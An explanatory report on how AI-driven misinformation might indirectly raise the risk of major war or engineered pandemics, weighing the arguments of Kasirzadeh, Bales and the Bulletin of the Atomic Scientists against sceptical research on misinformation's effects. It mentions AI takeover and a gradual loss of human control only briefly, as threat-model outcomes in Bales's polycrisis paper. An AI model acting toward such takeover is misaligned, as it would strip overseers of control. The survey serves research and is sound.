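# Indirect pathways from AI-driven information harms to war and engineered pandemics

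## What an indirect pathway to catastrophe is

An indirect pathway to catastrophe is a chain of causes in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes a major war or a deadly pandemic more likely by changing what people believe, whom they trust or how their politics works. People do the damage, acting on what they have come to believe, so AI does not have to escape human control, fire a weapon or design a virus.

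A fake video made with AI might start a war between two nuclear-armed states whose troops face each other across a disputed border. The video, posted online, shows soldiers from one side shooting prisoners from the other. Crowds in the prisoners' country demand a response, and the government has a few hours to decide on it while its intelligence service still cannot tell whether the footage is real. The government orders an artillery strike. Its opponent knows that its own soldiers shot nobody, so it mistakes the strike for the start of a planned invasion and hits back much harder. Within a month the two countries are fighting a full war.

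A pandemic might start more slowly. Officials in one country come to believe, wrongly, that a rival is secretly developing a biological weapon. Their belief rests on forged laboratory records, which AI made easy to produce in bulk, and on a year of online rumours that they read along with everyone else. Afraid of facing such a weapon without one of their own, they start a secret programme, whose scientists make a virus more contagious without needing AI's help with the biology. The virus later escapes from the laboratory.

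Both stories are invented, but the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus has described a scenario much like the first. In an interview published in the Taipei Times (2023), he imagined people using AI to cause mayhem in order to manipulate markets. In his scenario, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into "nuclear war or something like that".

### Who makes the argument, and why

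Most people who argue that AI could cause catastrophe indirectly are reacting against the best-known account of how AI could destroy humanity. In that account, a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, pursues a carelessly chosen goal and removes humanity because humanity is in the way. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" picture because it depends on one abrupt event. The paper contrasts it with an "accumulative" picture, in which smaller harms, including misinformation, build up and weaken a society's institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a collapse.

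The disagreement is partly about which research matters. Researchers who study AI takeover have mostly worked apart from those who study discrimination, surveillance or misinformation. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he said were not "existentially serious". If present harms lead towards catastrophe, this separation is a mistake, and anyone who cares about catastrophe has a reason to care about misinformation too.

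Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, set out to join the two fields. They proposed that already documented effects of AI could raise the chance of nuclear war, pandemics and other known dangers, even without human-level AI, and they diagrammed the causal routes. Marcus came to a similar view in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, writing about the chatbots of 2023. Marcus argued that a system's potential for harm depends less on its intelligence than on its access to the world and who is using it. Marcus suggested that terrorism with help from language models (AI systems that produce text), perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of something worse than Covid-19. Marcus wrote "We have no earthly idea" about the likelihood of this, and added that worrying about present systems was no reason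 to stop worrying about future ones.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that vivid disasters draw attention away from the slow harms of everyday AI use. They argue that these slow harms may contribute to a later catastrophe, not that they are worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*, a yearly judgement of how close the world is to man-made disaster, warns that AI could strengthen disinformation campaigns and damage the public discussion needed to address nuclear war and pandemics.

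### Terms

The damage in both opening stories comes through what people read, hear or see. This kind of damage is called *information harm*, and it covers false belief, manipulation, lost trust and deepened division.

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the person spreading it intends. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. The forger who posts the border video is spreading disinformation, while a frightened parent who believes it and passes it on is spreading only misinformation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, like many others, use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes. The wider sense is more useful here because a government that acts on a false report is in the same trouble whether or not the report was meant to deceive. A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to look or sound real.

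True information can also do harm. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement on policy. Two voters may agree on most policies and still loathe each other's party. A steady supply of true stories about the other side's worst members could produce that loathing as effectively as lies could.

In this report, a *catastrophe* is a war or pandemic that kills on the order of a million people or more. An *engineered pandemic* is one caused by a pathogen that people deliberately modified or built. The threshold of a million deaths is far lower than the one in much of the literature on "existential" risk, which concerns human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pathway that could plausibly lead to two million deaths therefore counts here, even if it could not plausibly lead to extinction.

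On a *direct pathway*, AI supplies the means of mass harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. On an *indirect pathway*, AI changes beliefs, trust or politics in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Not all writers draw the boundary here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes tools and connected systems as direct channels, and people and institutions that act on information from AI as indirect ones. By that wording, a chatbot that teaches a terrorist to grow a virus would be an indirect danger, since a person has to act on the lesson. It makes more sense to call it direct, because the terrorist already wanted to kill and AI provided the means. A course overview from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, also separates the two this way. It lists AI's help to bioterrorists under one heading and disinformation, described as weakening a society's ability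 to deal with catastrophes, under another.

### Risk factors

Indirect pathways fit the concept of a *risk factor*, which the philosopher Toby Ord made precise in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. A risk factor is a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but raises the chance of one or weakens the response to it. Ord's main example is great-power war, which *The Precipice Revisited* defines as war between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs. Such a war might not end humanity's prospects by itself, but it could push the countries fighting it to build or use weapons that would.

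Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total existential risk over the coming century would fall if that factor alone were removed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the total risk at about one in six and guessed that removing great-power war would cut it by a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That reduction is one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. Ord put the chance that an asteroid would end humanity's prospects at far below one per cent. Someone working to keep the peace between China and the United States may therefore be doing more to prevent extinction than someone watching for asteroids. Ord wanted the concept to allow this kind of comparison.

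The sizes of different risk factors do not add up to the total risk, because the factors overlap. If information harm is dangerous mainly because it makes war more likely, then once war has been eliminated, eliminating information harm as well would reduce the risk very little. Under the lower threshold of a million deaths, a great-power war that Ord would count as a risk factor is itself the catastrophe, and information harm is a possible risk factor for it.

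Ord also called the idea dangerous, because nearly everything that people already think important has some bearing on how well humanity handles its worst problems. Good schools, for example, could count as a "security factor", Ord's term for a condition that lowers risk. Campaigners can therefore relabel their existing work as work against extinction. The worry applies with some force to misinformation, which is involved in almost every public problem. Calling misinformation a risk factor tells us very little until someone has estimated R − R₀.

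### Misuse, accident and structure

Another way to classify the dangers is by how AI causes harm. The usual categories had been *misuse*, where someone uses AI for a bad purpose, and *accident*, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

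Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an illustration. On one well-known reading, Europe's railways helped cause the war. Troop trains ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves ended up in a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but nobody misused the trains, and they ran as their engineers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

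Information harms can take any of these forms. The forged border video is misuse. If a fault had caused a news-summarising program to invent the massacre, that would be an accident. The harm can also be structural. Social networks choose what each user sees next with software called recommender systems, which their owners build to hold attention. If angry posts hold it best, two nations may enter a border standoff already hating each other, even though nobody forged anything and the software worked as designed.

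Some structural risks do not involve information harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example is AI that helps a state find its rival's hidden nuclear forces. The rival then has a reason to strike first in a crisis because it fears, perhaps correctly, that it will lose its ability to strike back.

The distinction affects what anyone can do about the danger. Catching a forger stops one video, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one person's behaviour would do little to change a structural risk, and that governments or companies have to act together to change the underlying conditions.

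### The links in order

A *link* is one cause-and-effect step in an indirect pathway. For war, the links are these:

1. AI changes beliefs or feelings. People come to believe something false, stop trusting sources that deserve trust, or grow to hate the other side.
2. The change produces a conflict. Hatred and false belief may lead people to attack each other inside a country; an angry or divided public may push its government towards war; or false information may mislead the decision-makers themselves during a crisis.
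3. The conflict grows until it kills on the order of a million people. Each step by which it becomes more violent, or draws in more dangerous weapons, is an *escalation*.

The three routes in the middle require very different things of AI. To turn a population violent, or to drag a government into a war it did not want, someone has to change a great many people's minds and keep them changed. To mislead a cabinet in a crisis, a forger may need to fool only a dozen people until the next morning. An experiment on how well chatbots persuade voters is therefore relevant to the two routes that go through the public, but has little relevance to the one that goes through a cabinet.

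For pandemics the chain begins in the same way and then divides:

1. AI changes beliefs.
2. False beliefs give a state, a group or a single person the intention to make a dangerous pathogen, or else they weaken the defence against one, for instance because people refuse a vaccine or ignore a quarantine.
3. The pathogen spreads until it kills on the order of a million people.

Someone who intends to make a pathogen still needs skill, equipment and time. AI might supply some of the skill, in which case a direct and an indirect pathway both contribute to the same event. The pathway through weakened defence requires no malice from anyone. The pathogen has another source, perhaps nature, and misinformation causes only the deaths that a better defence would have prevented.

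The war and pandemic chains can also overlap. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that rising tension between states could lead some of them to develop advanced biological weapons, so a false belief that brings two countries close to war may start a weapons programme even if they never go to war. Every step in a given route has to happen for that route to end in catastrophe, so the route is no more likely than its least likely step.

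### Four questions for every link

Two things that rise together need not be cause and effect. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who grows more isolated while talking to an AI assistant. The assistant may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be driving the person to the assistant, or both. The same uncertainty applies to hatred and hateful posts. Proving one link in a pathway also doesn't prove the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence of a harmful mechanism is different from evidence that the mechanism can lead all the way to a permanent existential outcome. The same is true of a war that kills a million people.

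Some real effects are too small to matter, but even an effect that looks small can matter a good deal if it lasts or if the few people it affects are dangerous. Li and colleagues note that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, though they add that searching through subgroups produces false findings unless the study is well designed.

*How much of it is due to AI?* Forgery and propaganda existed for centuries before AI, so the relevant measure is the *marginal effect of AI*, the difference between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it. If the crowds in the opening story would have believed an old photograph with a false caption just as readily, the deepfake had no marginal effect, no matter how terrible the war was.

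AI could also weaken some links in these pathways. The tools that forge a video may help an analyst expose it before the cabinet meets. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a media file, which could make fakes easier to detect and disinformation more expensive. It concludes that such possibilities make the size of the danger more uncertain but do not cancel it. For some links, it may be unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

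## The case that information harms raise the risk of catastrophe

To deal with a danger such as a pandemic or an arms race, a society has to notice it, agree on what to do and then do it. People who think that information harms raise the risk of catastrophe mostly argue that AI is damaging this ability. On their view, even lies that have nothing to do with viruses or missiles can be dangerous. For example, a country that has spent five years fighting over invented claims of election fraud may be unable to organise a quarantine, because half its people assume that the government is lying about the disease too.

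### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram

The 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen contains the most explicit map of this argument. Its diagram starts with the AI of that time and the near future. Arrows lead from AI to relations between states, corporations and citizens, and to cybersecurity and social media. More arrows lead from these to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons and pandemics. Other arrows lead to general risk factors, such as poor political decision-making, which make any danger harder to handle.

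Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace information harms back to advertising, which gives social networks a reason to promote whatever holds attention, including angry posts. Users end up among people who already agree with them. As they become more polarised they spread more misinformation, and propagandists exploit the division and deepen it. The paper's example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran influence campaigns during the 2016 American election. It used Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users into large groups, then gradually prepared them to accept disinformation. Deepfakes also create a *liar's dividend*, which means that a politician caught on a real video can call it fake because everyone knows that videos can be faked.

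Social media could raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. It could worsen general risk factors, because polarised voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a legislature that cannot compromise will struggle to pass laws against serious dangers. It could make pandemics harder to control, because masks, quarantines and vaccines work only if the public cooperates. It could also increase environmental risk, for much the same reasons.

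Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram links nuclear war to hostility between states, which an AI arms race could increase, but it has no arrow from social media to nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the paper, they list nuclear war among the dangers whose severity depends on what the public does, but they don't explain how. People can slow a virus by staying at home, but they have no comparable way to slow a missile. The best route in the diagram from information harm to nuclear war is therefore through politics. For instance, a United States Senate split along party lines may never reach the two-thirds majority needed to approve an arms-control treaty.

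The evidence for the arrows is uneven:

| Arrow | Proposed mechanism | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI to social media | Recommender systems reward anger, and propagandists take advantage | Data: documented campaigns and published studies of how misinformation spreads |
| Social media to political decision-making | Polarised representatives will not compromise | Plausibility: no example of a law that failed for this reason |
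| Social media to pandemics | People who distrust the authorities ignore health measures | Part data: misinformation circulated widely during Covid-19, but the paper has no estimate of its effect |
| Hostility between states to nuclear war | An AI arms race turns military and makes a first strike likelier | Plausibility |
| Hostility between states to biological weapons | Fear of a rival leads a state to develop them | Plausibility, plus the weakness of the treaty that bans them, which has a yearly budget of $1.4 million |

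The evidence is best at the beginning of the chain and gets weaker closer to catastrophe. For the arrows out of social media, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite three works, including an earlier paper by Dori-Hacohen. In another of the three, a 2021 article, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that small decisions about algorithms may be changing how people gather information and make choices, with effects that nobody has yet worked out. That is a good reason for research, but it doesn't show that the effects are large or even harmful.

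Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen chose to say little about AI's benefits, although they expect it to help with many of the same dangers, and chose not to assess whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall. They also put no numbers on the arrows. They suggest that an effect with more arrows coming out of it might matter more, which would make relations between states the most important thing to study, but they call such deductions "speculative at best".

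They defend working with such uncertain material by appealing to expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. The argument is weaker for the smaller catastrophes that count here. A one-in-a-million increase in the chance of human extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths, even ignoring future generations. The same increase in the chance of a war that kills two million people means two. For wars and pandemics of this size, someone has to show that the change in probability is more than tiny and that it is an increase, which is impossible without counting the benefits.

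### Damage that builds up until a shock

The harms may also add up, which a diagram of separate arrows doesn't show. Kasirzadeh bases her account of "accumulative" risk on this possibility, describing a society that weakens slowly until a shock breaks it permanently. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads through its connections to others, as when one failed power station overloads the next, and may grow as it spreads. If it pushes the system past a threshold, the system changes abruptly, even if the pressure built slowly.

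Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds. Forgeries are so common that people can no longer check what is true. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and people carry on with their lives in poor conditions.

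Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have made people distrust their governments and each other, so they resist efforts to restore order. Each government is too busy at home to help anyone else. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout has another cause, but misinformation turns what would have been a terrible month into a collapse. Testing this idea would require comparing how societies with more and less trust cope with similar shocks, which Kasirzadeh does not do. She also assumes from the start that public discussion has become almost impossible, so the scenario can't show that AI would bring this about.

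One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic did disrupt economies and supply chains all over the world, but most of them recovered, which counts against the idea that such damage is permanent. The objection matters less for this report, since a war can count as a catastrophe without doing permanent damage.

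Her other objector says that nobody could track so many small harms interacting over decades. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as a strength because it is realistic, and proposes a network of monitoring bodies modelled on the regulators who watch for risks to the whole financial system. These bodies would warn when the damage approached a dangerous level. But she leaves defining that level, simulating the process and estimating its probability to later work. Until someone does that work, a regulator could not distinguish a society close to collapse from one with temporary problems.

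Similarly, *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likens AI to nuclear winter, with its slow and uncertain chain of effects, rather than to the sudden destruction of nuclear war.

### Harms that make each other worse

The philosopher Adam Bales has stated the idea of interacting harms more exactly. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that aggravate one another, and a *threat model* is a close examination of one way in which something could go wrong. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, combines the two and splits the result into three claims:

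1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons, unemployment and concentrated power.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total damage will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

The second claim matters most for misinformation. Bales's claim is that H(A and B) is much greater than H(A) + H(B), where H(A) is the harm that A does alone. Suppose that a virus would kill 600,000 people in a country that trusted its health officials. Suppose also that a disinformation campaign would kill nobody in an ordinary year, so a researcher who studied it then would find it harmless. If the virus arrives during the campaign, people ignore the quarantine and 1.1 million die, which is 500,000 more than the virus and the campaign would have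 killed separately.

Experiments run in quiet times might miss an effect that misinformation has only in emergencies. This is probably the best reply to the point that most misinformation seems to do little damage, but it is an uncomfortable one, because it lets a believer dismiss almost any finding of no effect. Anyone who uses it ought to look at past emergencies, where the effect should be visible if it exists.

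Bales argues that harms would interact because some reduce a society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who can buy private protection have less reason to press for action. Disinformation that spreads while AI is already changing the world quickly leaves people badly informed, distrustful and unable to agree on what the problems are. The harms can also reinforce each other. For example, disinformation might make a society work less well and so raise unemployment, and alienated workers might then believe more disinformation.

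Bales supposes that, at the start, many governments and companies still share power, people can still keep up with the pace of change, and no AI system has limitless ambitions. The main outcomes Bales describes are extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, and an AI takeover that a weakened society fails to stop. Pandemics and nuclear war appear only in a footnote, as dangers to which such a society might be more vulnerable. The polycrisis paper is therefore useful mainly for the middle step of the pathway, in which information harm reduces a society's capacity.

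Bales concludes that the polycrisis model is plausible enough to deserve further evaluation, but does not claim to have shown that a polycrisis is likely or that anyone should already be working to prevent one. Bales compares the exercise to NASA's planning for ways a space mission might fail, in which engineers study plausible failures without having to prove that they will happen. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Bales deliberately sets the benefits aside. Bales also notes that one harm can help prevent others. For example, a dramatic accident with AI might frighten governments into regulating it carefully.

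*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI could reduce a society's capacity through its effects on institutions. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the primary. Election deception is old, but it had become almost free to produce, while finding out what had happened and correcting it remained slow and expensive. Public offices face the same imbalance, because one person with a language model can now write thousands of different, reasonable-looking comments on a proposed regulation, and officials may be legally required to process every one.

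Activists had already done something like this by hand. After the 2020 election, they sent so many public records requests that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. The example shows that the weakness is real and that people could exploit it without AI. AI lets them do so more cheaply and on a larger scale.

They also fear that reliance on a few similar AI systems is leading people to make the same mistakes, even when nobody lies. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows why this matters. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 take their answer from a single chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues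 accept that voters were never fully independent, since they have always shared newspapers and events. But a rival newspaper can publicly correct a false story, whereas only the user sees what a chatbot tells them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a society with damaged institutions will be less able to coordinate against more advanced risks from AI, though they do not say how much less.

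### Disinformation as a "threat multiplier"

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has brought the argument to a wide audience. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded it in 1945, and it has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Its experts set the clock's hands closer to midnight when they think the danger is greater.

Doomsday Clock announcements linked information harms to catastrophe before ChatGPT's release. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) named nuclear war and climate change as the two great dangers and called "cyber-enabled information warfare" a threat multiplier that reduced society's ability to respond to them. The 2025 announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), similarly called misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories a "potent threat multiplier". Herbert Lin, a member of the board that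 sets the Clock, said that AI could accelerate the existing disorder (Dombovari, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*, 2025).

In January 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), warns about damaged public discussion in relation to climate change as well as war and pandemics. At the announcement, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa went further, calling the state of the information world "the crisis beneath all crises" (Euronews, 2026).

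The statement gives less weight to information. It blames the world's position on a failure of leadership and calls the rise of nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant". None of the four remedies it lists concerns misinformation. A longer companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), calls for governance of AI and social media platforms. As evidence, it says that the American president shared AI-made videos promoting "medbeds", imaginary healing machines from a conspiracy theory, and that Russia and China have used deepfakes in campaigns. These examples show that powerful people spread fakes, but not that the fakes changed any decision about nuclear weapons or disease.

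The magazine devoted much of an issue to the subject in March 2026. Drollette (2026) introduces the issue in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, arguing that deception is ancient, but that AI makes realistic fakes so quickly and in such quantities that nobody can identify them in time. Part of the essay is the familiar argument that deepfakes encourage a general distrust of evidence and expertise, conspiracy theories flourish, and a society without shared facts gets little done about health, climate or anything else.

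The other part concerns people who make decisions in a crisis. Drollette points to Lin's three hypothetical scenarios of nuclear escalation and to an article by Polina Sinovets about October 2022. Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the false claim that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. In Sinovets's account, Putin wanted to justify in advance his possible use of a nuclear weapon, and to frighten Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. The episode was serious, but Putin was using the disinformation and already knew the truth, and he did not use a nuclear weapon.

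Others who worry about crises start from real mistakes. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) describes a near-miss in which a language model's false report about a Chinese ship led American forces to prepare to intercept it, and complains that fear of rogue AI has distracted people from the incident. This danger doesn't require a decline in public trust, because even a united country can act on a bad intelligence report.

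The *Bulletin* calls disinformation a multiplier but has never published a number. The term would apply whether disinformation raised the yearly chance of nuclear war by one per cent of its existing value (a multiplier of 1.01) or doubled it (a multiplier of 2), but only the larger effect would justify putting disinformation near the top of a list of dangers. Readers can't infer the number from the Clock either, because the board sets the hands by judgement and considers many dangers together, from nuclear weapons to floods.

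If disinformation was already a threat multiplier in 2020, before anyone could generate a convincing video at home, AI is responsible only for the increase since then. Lin argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models produce far more material and require far less skill, so many more people can now do this kind of damage. That explains why the supply of false material should grow, but not how much more of it people will believe.

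### The argument in steps

These writers differ in method and in how far they go, but most of them share an argument about society's capacity to respond:

1. AI makes information harms more common or more severe than they would otherwise be.
2. Information harms weaken a society's ability to recognise dangers, agree on a response and carry it out.
3. Societies need this ability to prevent major wars and to limit pandemics.
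4. The loss of ability is large enough to make a difference, even after allowing for the ways in which AI helps.
5. Therefore AI, by way of information harms, makes a catastrophe more likely.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Nobody in this group tests the whole chain, and the group supports some premises much better than others.

Writers who make this case have good evidence that AI makes false and manipulative material cheaper to produce. Bales cites several studies in which text from language models persuaded people about as well as text by human writers. This evidence supports part of the first premise, but the rest of the premise depends on whether the additional material reaches people and changes their beliefs, which these writers mostly assume.

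Controlling a pandemic clearly requires public cooperation, since a quarantine does little if people ignore it. The need is less obvious for preventing war, because a few leaders and diplomats can settle a crisis even when people within their countries loathe each other. In 1972, when Americans were bitterly divided over Vietnam, the United States signed its first major agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. Deep division may still make such agreements harder to reach, but this is an assumption in the work cited here, which does not compare divided countries with united ones.

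The fourth premise has the least support, because both Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's work and Bales's deliberately exclude AI's benefits. This is a reasonable way to explore what could go wrong, but it cannot show whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely on balance. A reader who cites them in support of the fifth step is therefore claiming more than they did.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that information harms weaken societies. The writers support this claim with mechanisms, a thought experiment and some worrying cases, but they don't measure how much capacity any society has lost. Elections are one of the few areas where researchers have looked for a large effect of disinformation on what a society does. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little impact on election results so far, but adds that this could change as AI improves.

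## The case that misinformation has too little effect to matter

Many researchers who study media and elections agree that AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce, but doubt that the lower cost leads to many more false beliefs. If they are right, the routes to catastrophe that depend on changing public opinion fail at the first step.

### More, better and personalised misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published the year after ChatGPT appeared. They answered fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

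Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the concern about quantity with the *demand-side argument*. They reason that extra misinformation spreads further only if falsehoods were scarce before, or if many people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. Neither seems to be true, because the supply of misinformation has long exceeded what people want to consume. For example, a man who wants to read that vaccines are poison can already find more free posts saying so than he could read in a lifetime. AI could add another million without increasing the time he spends reading them. People who don't want to read such posts will ignore the new ones as they ignored the old ones.

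One piece of evidence is that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, even though they are about equally easy to find online everywhere. Another comes from January 2021, when the far-right social network Parler was taken offline after the attack on the US Capitol. People consumed as much fringe content as before because they moved to similar sites, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024).

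In an emergency, what people want to read is less settled than it was for Parler's users. An hour after news of a border clash, millions of people want to know what happened and hardly anyone can tell them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. They see no reason why it should do better there than authentic content, but in the first hours of a crisis there may be no authentic content.

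Sceptics reply that better fakes would add little, because forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't use it. A real photograph with a false caption works well enough, since people who believe misinformation care more about whether a story supports their side than about how polished it looks. Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about the liar's dividend, the ability of politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a real recording, by 2017, well before today's AI tools existed. Whether people accept such a denial depends mostly on whether they already trust the politician.

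They also calculate that, because most people read far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for both to gain the same amount of reading. If a reader sees fifty reliable articles for each misleading one, making the reliable articles one per cent more appealing leads her to read an extra half an article. Misleading articles would have to become fifty per cent more appealing to gain as much.

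Misinformation's share of the news people consume is a reasonable measure of their news diet but a poor measure of danger, since fifty accurate articles about football and tax do not offset the harm from one forged video of a massacre. Simon and Altay have since conceded that falling costs will probably help producers of misinformation proportionally more than reliable publishers. Publishing an AI system's mistakes damages a newspaper's reputation, but hoaxers have little reputation to lose.

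Sceptics point out that writing the message was never the main obstacle to personalised misinformation. A campaign still has to pay a platform to show it to the right person, who may scroll past. Studies of targeted political advertising find small effects at best, and voters dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information.

A chatbot that someone regards as a friend might be more persuasive. The 2023 paper dismissed this possibility as speculative, but Simon and Altay addressed it two years later by looking at romantic couples. Couples tend to agree about politics because people choose partners who already share their views, and there is little evidence that partners change each other's views. Simon and Altay therefore see little reason to expect a chatbot to do so. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company could alter a chatbot that a million people confide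 in, while no campaign could change what a million partners say at once. Simon and Altay accept that they can't rule this out, but they expect that someone would notice and that there would be a backlash.

### A year of elections

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected AI to disrupt them. Simon and Altay collected counts of how much of the material in circulation involved AI:

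| Place | What was in the count | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |

A small share could still include one fake that mattered. The best-known possible example is a fake audio clip that went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 election. It suggested that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay say the clip's effect is unclear. They think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the clip's popularity and the election result.

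Small effects might also add up over time, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative picture requires. The sceptics' best evidence against this is an American experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with very little effect. Eight months is short compared with the decades Kasirzadeh has in mind, but anyone who believes in slow accumulation should have expected a larger effect.

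Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections, which would have shown up in the polls, but doesn't rule out subtle ones.

Simon reaches the same conclusion in a later opinion article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts that chatbots can change people's opinions, but notes that the participants in a leading study were paid to talk to them. He is more concerned that governments and news organisations will use AI carelessly and lose the public's trust. Like Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, he fears for institutions, but he doesn't think persuasive lies will do most of the damage.

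Nyhan, Pan and colleagues predicted in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026) that most people would continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion would remain difficult to produce. They expected AI to matter most where it gives weaker groups abilities they used to lack and where governments that control its development build their preferred stories into it.

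In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Full Fact and the University of Westminster (2026) examined false claims made with AI and judged that sixty of them had little or no potential to cause specific harms. Seventeen were only slightly inaccurate. Nineteen, such as a claim that a particular car had survived a fire, would not lead anyone to do anything important. Too few people believed the other twenty-four. This is useful evidence about typical fakes, but a single fake that started a riot would matter more than all sixty.

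### A small, committed audience

Budak and colleagues argue that much of the alarm about social media comes from large numbers cited without context. Before the 2016 election, posts by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's example, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up only 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

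A small minority of people sees most misinformation. Around the same election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. The average user in that group therefore saw about 400 times as much of this material as the average user outside it. Between 2016 and 2019, fewer than 1 per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of vaccine-sceptical content.

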